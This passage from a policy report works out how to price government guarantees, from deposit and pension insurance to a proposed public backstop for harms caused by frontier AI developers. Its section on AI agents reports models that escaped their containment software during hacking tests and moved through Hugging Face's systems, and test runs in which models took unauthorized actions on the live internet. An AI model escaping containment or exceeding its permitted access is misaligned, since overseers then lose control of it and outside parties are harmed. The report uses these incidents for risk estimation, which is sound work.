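If the law gives officials wide discretion, or the government has given help beyond the legal limits before, the analyst should value possible changes separately from the written promise. The analyst should also assign a higher probability to extra help in a bad economy, when many firms are failing at once. Using one average probability for all years would miss some of the expected loss and some of the charge for market risk.

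### Rules and members that change

Long projections often assume that premiums will stay at today's level, which can be unrealistic. According to Flanagan and colleagues' history of deposit insurance, most banks paid nothing in 2006. Premiums then ranged from 5 to 43 basis points in 2007, 7 to 77.5 in 2009, and 1.5 to 40 from 2016. A ten-year estimate made in 2006 on that assumption would have used the wrong premiums for nine of the ten years.

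Membership can change too, and the safest companies have the most reason to leave. Suppose a program insures 80 safe companies with expected claims of $2 million a year each and 20 risky ones with expected claims of $32 million each. Expected claims total $800 million a year, so a flat premium of $8 million breaks even if every company stays. But the safe companies are paying four times their expected claims. If half of them leave, premium income falls to $480 million while expected claims fall only to $720 million. Raising the premium to $12 million would close the gap if no one else left.

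Mitchell and colleagues report that the PBGC's model assumed plans would end only when their sponsors were in distress, although many healthy companies were transferring their pensions to private insurers. The PBGC replied that losing those plans' assets was no cause for concern because the plans were fully funded. That is a fair answer about assets, but the agency still loses the premiums those plans paid.

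Models can also hold constant some relationships that change in a crisis. The PBGC's model kept the correlations between investments at their historical levels. Lucas notes that CBO's 2005 pension model assumed growth in liabilities was unrelated to market conditions.

CBO found that pension premiums would have to rise 6.5-fold, "assuming no company leaves". An analyst who makes this assumption should rerun the estimate with some departures and at least one change in premiums, and publish costs year by year so that readers can ignore the distant years if they distrust them.

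### Assets that nobody can trade

Option pricing gives a single answer only if someone can trade the underlying asset. In the stock-market example, the put had to cost $9.10 because a trader could offset it exactly with shares and cash, which financial economists call replication. A guarantee that pays after a terrorist attack can't be replicated this way, because there is no asset to trade that represents the risk of an attack. Černý and Hodges explain in *The Theory of Good-Deal Pricing in Financial Markets* that the price is then no longer unique.

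Bernardo and Ledoit (2000), in *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing*, give an example. A share costs $1 today and will be worth $2, $1 or nothing, with equal probability. The interest rate is zero. An option pays $1 if the share reaches $2 and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is 33 cents. No combination of shares and cash matches the option in all three cases. Half a share costs 50 cents and always pays at least as much as the option, so the option must cost less than 50 cents. It must also cost more than zero, since it might pay and its holder never owes anything. At any price in between, no one can make a riskless profit.

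To narrow this range, Bernardo and Ledoit also rule out deals that are too good to last. They assume that no deal's average gain can be more than twice its average loss. Someone who bought the option for 25 cents could also borrow half a share and sell it. The buyer would gain 25 cents if the share ended at $2 or at nothing, and lose 25 cents if it ended at $1, so the average gain would be exactly twice the average loss. A seller reaches the same limit at 40 cents, so the price must be between 25 and 40 cents.

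The same method works for a rare event with no related asset to trade. Let p be the event's probability, c the price per dollar of cover, and L the highest ratio of average gain to average loss that the analyst considers plausible. A buyer's average gain is p(1 − c) and average loss is (1 − p)c, while a seller's are the reverse. Applying the limit to both gives:

p / (p + L(1 − p)) ≤ c ≤ Lp / (1 − p + Lp)

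A guarantee that pays $10 billion with a probability of 1% has an expected loss of $100 million, but its possible prices span a wide range.

| Highest plausible ratio of gain to loss | Lowest price ($ millions) | Highest price ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 198 |
| 5 | 20 | 481 |
| 10 | 10 | 917 |
| No limit | 0 | 10,000 |

If payouts would come mainly in bad economic times, the analyst can rule out prices below $100 million, but no similar argument gives an upper limit.

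*Beyond arbitrage* (Cochrane and Saa-Requejo, 2000) instead limits the Sharpe ratio, which is a deal's average profit above the risk-free return divided by the standard deviation of that profit. The stock market in the earlier example had an average return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, for a ratio of 0.3. If the ratio from selling the $10 billion guarantee could be no higher than 0.3, the guarantee's price could be at most about $400 million. With a limit of 0.6, it could be at most about $700 million. Neither method includes a rule for choosing the limit.

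These ranges assume that everyone knows the probability is 1%. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, and the highest plausible ratio of gain to loss is 5, the price could be from $4 million to $926 million. An analyst who reports one price for such a guarantee has chosen a probability and a charge for risk, and should state both.

### Prices in a panic

When market prices are available, the estimate depends on their date. Miller used Merton's method to estimate the cost of guaranteeing the debts of all listed US companies for a year, at the end of each quarter from 1971 to 2022. The median was $6 billion, and the peak, in the first quarter of 2009, was $983 billion. A few such quarters raised the average to $29.8 billion, almost five times the median.

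In a crisis, asset prices fall partly because buyers are hard to find. Suppose a bond that promises $100 in a year trades at $80 and the interest rate is zero. Of the $20 discount, $6 might be for expected default losses, $5 for market risk and $9 for illiquidity. A guarantee that made the bond as easy to sell as a Treasury security would be worth $20 to the bond's owner. It would cost a government that could wait for repayment only $11, which covers the expected default losses and market risk. Recording the cost as $20 would make a useful rescue look too expensive.

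The case for using crisis prices is that they show what else the government could have got for its money. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that the Treasury received securities worth $78 for every $100 it invested under its program for healthy banks, and $41 under its programs for riskier companies. By the same method, Berkshire Hathaway received $110 for every $100 it invested in Goldman Sachs, and Gulf investors received $123 from Barclays. Mitsubishi received only $91 from Morgan Stanley, and the panel's advisers warned against comparing these deals directly with the Treasury's. Still, the deals suggest that private investors demanded much better terms in the same panic.

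Illiquidity explains only a small part of the Treasury's overpayment. The panel attributed about 20% of the $78 billion shortfall to the cost of selling such large holdings, which leaves about $62 billion. Panic may also have lowered the prices of comparable securities, and this adjustment does not fully account for that. CBO reached a similar result. It valued securities at $183 billion that the Treasury had bought for $247 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Treasury paid 44% too much, watchdog says*.

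Using long-run average prices avoids the effect of panic, but it can also understate real risk. Default was more likely in early 2009 than in a normal year, so a government that set its fees for a normal year would have undercharged. For a commitment made during a crisis, crisis prices are the better starting point, but the analyst should estimate the effect of illiquidity separately so that readers can subtract it. For a permanent program, the analyst should average over good and bad years, because a price from a year like 2006 is probably too low.

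### Checking a headline number

Newspapers have reported both that the 2008 bailouts cost a fortune and that they made a profit. In a conference talk, Lucas (2018), in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, explained that people date the cost in three ways: when the government grants a guarantee, when it carries out the rescue, or afterwards by adding up the cash. In an article with the same title, Lucas (2019) put the direct cost at about $500 billion. A reader who has only one such number should ask:

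1. Is it cash, expected loss or market price, and does it subtract premiums and later repayments?
2. On what date did the analyst value the guarantee, and were markets calm or in a panic?
3. How many years does it cover, and does it assume that premiums, members and legal limits stay the same?
4. What would it be with a 1% yearly chance of a loss larger than any in the data?
5. Does it allow for insured firms taking more risk?
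6. Which traded price supports the charge for risk? If there is none, what are the highest and lowest charges the analyst would defend?

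## What a guarantee for frontier AI developers would cover

No government appears to have set terms for guaranteeing the losses that frontier AI developers might cause, so an estimator has to write the contract before pricing it. Suppose the government promises to compensate people harmed by a developer's AI model once the developer's own money and insurance run out. After one accident, it pays:

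payout = min(C, max(0, H − A − I))

H is the harm the developer is legally liable for, A is the part of the developer's assets that victims can collect, I is the amount private insurers pay, and C is the cap. The table assumes a developer with $15 billion of assets and $0.5 billion of insurance, and a cap of $50 billion.

| Harm ($ billions) | Developer and insurers pay ($ billions) | Government pays ($ billions) | Victims bear ($ billions) |
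|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 50 | 34.5 |

The estimator has to value the developer's assets as they would be after the accident, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future sales, which a disaster could destroy. If the $40 billion accident also cut the developer's assets to $5 billion, the government would pay $34.5 billion. Debts to other creditors can also reduce what victims collect. If the developer kept its $15 billion in assets but owed $20 billion to bondholders who ranked equally with the victims, the victims would collect only about $10 billion of those assets.

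### The terms of the contract

The formula excludes most ordinary claims, because the developer can pay them. But enough copyright suits could bankrupt a company, so the contract needs a list of covered harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses cover for AI catastrophes. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. A summary of the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI systems.

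The contract must also specify which losses from such an event count. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Deaths and property damage came to $56 billion. A guarantee that also covered lost output would have had to cover almost three times as much as one limited to deaths and property damage.

For the guarantee to pay, someone must also be liable. In Trout's 2024 proposal for government insurance, developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence and could sue only the developer. Trout also argues for combining clear liability with mandatory insurance in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). If victims instead had to prove negligence and succeeded in only half of cases, the guarantee's expected cost would fall by half, although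 the harm would be the same.

Existing contracts shift losses away from developers. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a hospital paid $100,000 in that period and lost $20 million, OpenAI would owe at most $100,000 under those terms. A guarantee of OpenAI's liabilities would not cover the rest.

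Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies should not receive a liability exemption (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The guarantee in the example would not exempt a developer from liability, because the developer would lose all its collectible assets before the government paid. A nuclear-style limit on liability would be harder to reconcile with his position.

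Whether the government pays anything can depend on what counts as one accident. Suppose the guarantee applies only to accidents that cause at least $1 billion of harm, and a faulty model update costs each of 1,000 businesses $30 million. If these losses count as one accident, the harm is $30 billion and the government pays $14.5 billion, but if they count as 1,000 accidents, none reaches the threshold and the government pays nothing. CSIS recommends that the law define the type of failure, the loss threshold and the official who certifies the event. It cites the drugmaker Merck's $1.4 billion dispute, settled only in 2024, over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack.

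Finally, a cap limits the government's bill but not the harm. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. A $50 billion cap would cover less than 0.5% of a similar loss. Trout concedes in an earlier proposal that the government could not pay either if a catastrophe ended human civilization.

### How this differs from guaranteeing debt

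If a developer owes $20 billion, loses its customers to a competitor and is left with $5 billion in assets, a guarantor of its debt pays the remaining $15 billion. The guarantee for AI harm pays nothing, because the developer has injured nobody.

A guarantor of debt also cannot lose more than the company owes, whereas harm to outsiders has no such limit. In the pension valuations, liabilities changed with interest rates, but an estimator could calculate them from workers' benefits. For a frontier AI developer, the estimator does not know H until after an accident.

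This makes share prices and credit spreads much less useful. The example developer's shareholders lose everything whether it causes $40 billion of harm or $400 billion. Share prices may therefore reflect the chance of a ruinous accident, but they contain almost no information about how far the harm would exceed the company's assets. They also reflect the more ordinary risk of business failure.

### Proposals for a public backstop

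Most proposals put private money ahead of the government's, but they leave out the amounts needed to calculate a price.

| Proposal | Private money | Government's role | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Mandatory insurance and an industry pool | Reinsurance for extreme losses | None in the abstract |
| Trout, 2024 | Fees from developers | Direct indemnity | A method for setting fees, but no dollar amount |
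| CSIS | Insurance and an industry pool | A later layer above both | None |
| Trout and colleagues | Insurance, a mutual insurer and possibly catastrophe bonds | Losses above the private layers | None |

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. In the nuclear program, by contrast, the industry's shared layer pays for large accidents. Neither the paper's abstract nor that of the published version gives a premium, a cap or the loss at which federal reinsurance would start.

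Trout would require developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power to participate. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate the damage from each possible disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a survey. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a developer would pay as much for a model it kept in a laboratory as for one it sold to millions of people.

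CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. It argues that the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing if optimists about AI insurance are right. But lawmakers cannot know in advance whether the optimists are right, so the guarantee has an expected cost from the day they make it.

CSIS also says that Trout and colleagues describe a possible AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the text of their report, $500 million and $13 billion are the first two layers of the nuclear program, and they note that the proportions in their diagram of AI cover are illustrative. The figures therefore only weakly support any particular level at which public cover would start.

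Other proposals focus on the private layers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favors requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement with captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive's money comes from its parent, so including it in both A and I would count it twice.

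The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a program, modeled on nuclear insurance, to cover technologies such as self-driving cars and health-care tools. According to its abstract, the article develops a pricing model, but the abstract contains no prices.

As of October 2026, no bill in Congress appeared to offer such a guarantee. The closest thing to a general federal framework was a House discussion draft from June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the draft's rules on incident reporting and limits on state laws, but no public insurance. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing federal proposals as unlikely to advance soon. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that some industry officials wanted a government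 backstop, but that does not establish what its terms would be.

### What insurers' decisions reveal

Insurers are excluding many AI losses from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

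Some insurers sell insurance specifically for AI risks, but they usually limit it to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. When Anthropic, another frontier developer, prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning.

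These limits show how much insurers are willing to lose, not how likely they think a loss is. If an insurer charged $1 million a year for $50 million of cover and expected at least to break even, it would have to put the chance of a full payout at no more than 2%. At a premium of $5 million, the chance could be as high as 10%. An estimator therefore needs the premium as well as the limit. Exclusions are even harder to interpret, since an insurer may exclude a small risk because it cannot measure it.

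*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists random losses and a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insurance. A cap can bound the maximum loss, but an insurer cannot work out what premium to charge from the cap alone.

Older policies that do not mention AI may still pay for AI losses. CSIS cites law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argue that fears about insurability are exaggerated, partly because existing policies already pay some AI claims. If they are right, I is larger than the advertised AI limits suggest. It will shrink if insurers use the exclusions that regulators have approved.

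Lawsuits provide evidence about smaller losses. The cumulative number of US suits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to data that CSIS cites. The losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline chatbot's mistake to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Even that settlement is less than a tenth of the $15.5 billion at which the example guarantee starts to pay.

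### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the open internet, and then moved through Hugging Face's internal systems for almost four days. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked an outside company during a test.

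The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions was probably between 4% and 15%.

The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can escape their limits, and that this was not extremely rare in these tests. To estimate a yearly claim rate for commercial use, an estimator would still need to know how often customers use agents under similar conditions, how often those agents take unauthorized actions, and how often the actions cause harm for which the developer is liable. Companies may also fail to notice or report some incidents.

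The cases provide much less evidence about extreme losses, because none caused substantial harm. As with other rare losses, a short record without a disaster is weak evidence of how likely one is. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten incidents is 90% if one incident in 100 becomes a catastrophe, and 99.9% if one in 10,000 does.

The expected cost depends heavily on how often an incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and a catastrophe would cost the government $50 billion. The expected cost is $500 million a year if one incident in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, and $5 million a year if one in a million does.

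Reactor engineers can multiply the probabilities of the known steps between a broken pipe and a major release of radioactive material. The Hugging Face case provides some evidence about containment and detection, but none about the later steps that would lead to an event such as a regional power failure. The evidence may also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

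Scenario exercises could improve estimates of H. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack to terrorism insurers and asks them to calculate the losses. In one nuclear scenario, total losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose similar exercises for AI. The AI exercises would show which losses fall on developers, insurers and the government in a given disaster, but not how likely the disaster is.

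### Why several developers could fail together

Insurers worry that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers. For the government, that would be a single developer's accident with a large H. A cause common to several developers is more dangerous because it could trigger several payouts at once.

Suppose the government guarantees three developers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $50 billion payout. The guarantees' expected cost is $1.5 billion a year whether or not the accidents are related. If the accidents are independent, the chance of two or more payouts in the same year is about one in 3,400. If all three always have the same cause, the chance is one in 100, and the government would pay $150 billion. A limit on total payments across developers would reduce that payment but leave victims to bear more of the loss.

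Similar training methods can leave different models with the same weakness, so one attack could cause losses at several developers. Trout and colleagues warn that attackers could corrupt training data used across the industry or find instructions that defeat many models' safeguards. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss. Developers also patch and replace their models quickly, which gives attackers less time to exploit any one weakness.

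Developers and their customers also share suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents depend on. Many businesses keep a backup model from another developer, but the backup won't help if both models run on the cloud service that failed. An outage might cause only lost business, which the guarantee may not cover. An attacker who took control of a shared supplier's software could cause much more physical harm.

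Stolen or copied models could spread a weakness further. A thief could remove a model's safeguards, and the developer could not repair or shut down the copy. One break-in at a shared supplier might expose several developers' models. The contract would have to state whether a developer remains liable for a stolen model, and whether a company that copies another's model shares responsibility for that model's faults.

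An attacker could also combine several systems, using one model to find a software flaw and another to exploit it. Suppose the attack causes $60 billion of harm, and the two liable developers have $10 billion each and no insurance. The developers can pay $20 billion between them, so the government should pay the remaining $40 billion. If it applied the formula separately to each developer with the full $60 billion as H, it would pay $50 billion for each, or $100 billion in total. The contract therefore has to divide the harm among the developers before calculating each payout.

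Shared causes of failure would also weaken an industry pool. If five developers promise to contribute equally to a $20 billion pool, each owes $4 billion. If an accident bankrupts one, the other four must pay $5 billion each to keep the pool at $20 billion. If it bankrupts three, the remaining two owe $10 billion each, just when investors may be least willing to lend to them. The government pays whatever they cannot, up to its cap.

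## Pricing a guarantee for frontier AI developers

Suppose a government guarantees five frontier AI developers. For each one, it covers up to $40 billion of losses beyond what the developer's collectible assets and private insurance can pay. Each developer has a 1% chance a year of an accident that uses up the full $40 billion, and smaller accidents never trigger the guarantee. These numbers are all invented, and the 1% is the hardest to replace with a real one.

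### Five developers and one common cause

The expected cost is 5 × 1% × $40 billion, or $2 billion a year. A five-year guarantee has a present value of $8.9 billion at a Treasury rate of 4% and $9.4 billion at 2%, so the choice of Treasury rate hardly matters.

As in the earlier example with three developers, a common cause concentrates the payouts without changing the expected cost. If the accidents are independent, the government pays something in 4.9% of years, almost always to the victims of only one developer's accident. If all five accidents have one common cause, the government pays nothing in 99% of years and owes $200 billion in the other 1%.

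Suppose the law also caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. The middle column of the table shows the case where half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a cause that affects all five.

| | Independent accidents | Half the risk shared | One common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any payout in a year | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Chance that all five layers are due | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
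| Expected cost without the total cap | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Expected cost with the total cap | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

If accidents are independent, the total cap saves only about $200,000 a year, because three developers would have to have accidents in the same year before it applied. If accidents share one common cause, the cap halves the government's expected cost but leaves victims $100 billion short after an accident. A budget office would record a saving of $1 billion a year, and victims' average losses would rise by the same amount.

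### Learning from years without a claim

The expected cost is proportional to the probability of an accident, so it ranges from $20 million to $10 billion a year as that probability goes from 0.01% to 5%. Five years without a claim would do little to narrow this range.

| Yearly chance of a full loss at each developer | Expected cost a year, no total cap | Chance of five claim-free years if accidents are independent | Chance of five claim-free years with one common cause |
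|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 million | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | $200 million | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | $2 billion | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| 5% | $10 billion | 27.7% | 77.4% |

An estimator can use such a record to set an upper bound on the risk. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of no loss in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the usual 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

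Five independent developers provide 25 trials in five years, so the bound is about 11%. If they share one cause of failure, the record provides only five trials, and the bound rises to about 45%. The guarantee would cost about $23 billion a year at the lower bound and $90 billion at the higher one. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 60 claim-free years if accidents are independent and 298 if they share a cause.

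A less demanding approach is to start with several possible probabilities and adjust their weights as evidence comes in. If an estimator considers the four probabilities in the table equally likely, the average is about 1.5%, for an expected cost of $3.1 billion a year. After five claim-free years, the expected cost falls to $1.5 billion if accidents are independent, but only to $2.7 billion if they share a single cause. The estimate is usable but depends heavily on which probabilities are included at the start. Without the 5% probability, the initial estimate would have been about $740 million.

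Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same for five years. The Substack writer aashishreddy contrasts AI with nuclear power, where reactor designs were relatively stable and earlier incidents helped insurers calibrate their risk models. If developers change their AI models so much that only the latest year is relevant, one claim-free year gives a bound of 45% if accidents are independent and 95% if they have a common cause. Claim-free years under older AI models may therefore justify hardly any reduction in the fee.

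### What share prices and default insurance can measure

Option methods use market prices instead of a record of claims, and more of these prices became available in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private at the start of December and had postponed its planned listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

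Investors can also use credit default swaps to insure the debts of some developers. At a price of 100 basis points, insuring $100 of debt costs $1 a year. The table uses October 2026 prices from CNA's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* and Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*.

| Developer | Public shares | Traded options | Price of default insurance (basis points a year) |
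|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Yes | About 84 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | About 104 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Since June 2026 | Since June 2026 | 266.5 |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Since November 2026 | No swaps apparent |
| OpenAI | No | No | No swaps apparent |

An estimator could put these prices into Merton's put formula, but the result would be only the value of guaranteeing a developer's debts. CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record* quotes an analyst who said that option prices implied moves of about 6% a day. If that is a standard deviation, annual volatility is about 95%. For an imaginary developer with $1 trillion of assets, $100 billion of debt and asset volatility at that level, a one-year guarantee of the debt would be worth $0.7 billion. Guarantees for five such developers would be worth $3.5 billion.

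That figure is close to the illustration's $2 billion but doesn't confirm it, because it measures the risk that the business loses most of its value for any reason, not the harm an accident would do to outsiders. It is also very sensitive to volatility. At a volatility of 60%, the guarantee of one developer's debt is worth about $3 million instead of $700 million.

The price of default insurance can at least suggest an upper limit on the probability of an accident that ruins a developer. Under the contract in the illustration, the government pays only after a developer's collectible assets run out, at which point the developer would normally default on its debts. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money, Meta's price of 104 basis points implies a risk-neutral default probability of 1.04% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7% a year. The chance of an accident that ruins Meta should be lower, because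 the 1.7% includes every other cause of default and a charge for market risk.

This limit applies only to accidents large enough to bankrupt Meta, which has far more assets than a small developer. It also holds only if investors have considered such accidents, and credit traders appear to be worried about borrowing. Reuters' *Les écarts des swaps de défaut de crédit liés à l'IA s'élargissent* linked the record swap prices of November 2026 to fears that returns on AI infrastructure would arrive too late for borrowers. The price of SpaceX's swaps rose from 110 basis points in late June, when they began trading, to 266.5 in late October. Assuming the same 40% recovery rate, the implied default probability rose from 1.8% to 4.4%. An estimator who treated this increase as a rise in accident risk would have raised the expected cost of one developer's layer from $0.7 billion to $1.8 billion a year,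 although nothing in the credit reports concerned accidents.

The market for these swaps is also thin. CNA notes that even large companies' swaps sometimes trade fewer than ten times a day, so one small transaction can move the price. For OpenAI and Anthropic, investors use swaps on the two developers' computing suppliers, such as Oracle and Alphabet, according to 聯合新聞網's *怕AI熱潮翻車 投資人搶買CDS避險 連輝達、Meta保費也飆新高* (2026). But a supplier could default because it built too many data centers, even if no AI accident occurs.

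An expected rescue would distort these prices, as it does the prices of bank options. Suppose ruinous accidents are the only cause of default and have a 1% chance each year. A credit default swap should then cost about 60 basis points. If investors think the government would save the developer's creditors half the time, the price falls to 30 basis points, and an estimator who ignored the rescue would infer a 0.5% chance of an accident. The estimated cost of the five guarantees would then fall from $2 billion to $1 billion because investors expected more government help. Swaps may also fail to pay when a company collapses. They did not pay when UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, because the committee that rules on such claims decided that the takeover was not a default.

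Comparing options on individual firms with options on an index, as Kelly and colleagues did for banks, would not price a guarantee for frontier AI developers. OpenAI has no traded options, and Alphabet's share price depends heavily on advertising. Even with perfect data, the comparison would show whether investors expected the government to protect shareholders, while the guarantee protects people outside the firm.

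Financial filings are more useful for estimating where the government's layer begins. Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Suppose an accident caused $150 billion of harm, the company had no other assets or insurance, and the suppliers owed that $69.8 billion ranked equally with the victims. The victims would collect about $90 billion from the company, and the government would pay its full $40 billion. If the suppliers had no claim, the government would pay only $18.2 billion.

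### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors would have to think about accidents if they bought a bond whose payout depended on one. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026, in AI Frontiers) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. As with the flood insurance program's bonds, investors would put up money in advance and lose some or all of it after a specified disaster. The developer would pay them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.

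Reti and Weil calculate the coupon from the expected loss, as a share of the money invested, and a "risk multiple" that rewards investors for bearing the risk:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

They use an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Their range is higher than the multiples of roughly 2 to 5 on past catastrophe bonds, which allows for AI being harder to model. They assume five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. That $50 million would buy about $350 million of cover at a 14% coupon and $500 million at 10%.

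Reti and Weil introduce the 2% with "we estimate" and give no accident scenarios, claims data or survey to support it. Past bonds provide some support for the multiple, but a multiple for hurricanes is not evidence of how often AI accidents happen. The next table keeps the $50 million budget and the 4–6 multiple and changes only the expected loss.

| Expected loss a year | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
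|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0–1.4% | $3.6–5 billion |
| 1% | 5–7% | $710 million–1 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $360–500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $140–200 million |

The $10 million per developer is also a guess, based on what the developers already spend on safety research and compliance. The amount of cover therefore depends on two assumptions, and neither is based on the price of AI risk.

Daniel Reti is the chief executive of a startup that works on measuring AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers author profile. His company could benefit from a market that needed such measurements, which is a reason to want independent evidence for the 2%.

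The five-developer guarantee has an expected loss of 1%, so the same multiple gives a coupon of 5% to 7%. At that rate, private investors would charge $10 billion to $14 billion a year to cover the whole $200 billion, and they would have to set aside the full amount in advance. Reti and Weil's initial bonds would cover at most 0.25% of it, and the $3 billion to $5 billion they hope the market could reach within years would cover at most 2.5%.

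A small bond could still help the government estimate a price. The government could offer investors 0.25% of its exposure on the same terms as its own guarantee and see what coupon they demanded. A 7% coupon would mean they probably put the expected loss below 7%, since otherwise they would expect to lose money. The government would not know how far below, because the coupon could reflect a 1% expected loss plus a risk premium six times as large, or a 3.5% expected loss plus an equal premium.

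The bond would also have to pay in the same circumstances as the guarantee. Reti and Weil consider payouts based on court awards, on industry-wide losses, or on a measurable event such as an AI system gaining access to too many resources. Court awards would match the guarantee most closely, but victims and investors might wait years for a decision. Payouts based on a measurable event would be faster but could produce a misleading price. If such events happened in 2% of years and only one in ten led to a $40 billion loss, the bond's expected loss would be ten times the guarantee's.

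Bonds covering AI accidents would also be less attractive to investors than bonds covering hurricanes, because an accident severe enough to trigger a payout would probably reduce the value of AI shares too. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, but they would lose money on that bet whenever the shares rose, so the bonds would still need a high coupon.

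They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale would be weak evidence of that, because investors could also stay away if they didn't trust the trigger or couldn't judge the risk.

### Asking experts

A government could also ask experts for the probability directly. Trout would set developers' fees from a yearly survey of independent experts and the developers themselves. He would pay respondents according to their scores under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. This method can reward people immediately, whereas ordinary forecasting contests reward them only after the event, which in this case may not happen for a century.

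Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a $40 billion accident is above 1%, and what share of respondents will say yes. Everyone guesses 20%, but 30% say yes. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, because that answer was more common than people predicted. Each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

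The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share that view than others will. Answering honestly therefore offers the best chance of giving a surprisingly common answer, provided most other respondents are honest too.

However, developers have a strong reason to lie. Suppose 50 people answer, and each developer's annual fee is the average of their probabilities times $40 billion. A developer that reports 0% instead of its true belief of 2% lowers the average by 0.04 percentage points and its fee by $16 million. The reward for honesty would have to exceed that.

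Trout suggests either offering a much larger reward or ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. If its answer were ignored, a developer would no longer gain by understating the risk, but it could raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating it. Trout would also make independent experts the vast majority of respondents, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Participants could not survey other experts shortly beforehand, because the method depends on them using private knowledge to predict others' answers. Widely published forecasts of AI risk could cause the same problem.

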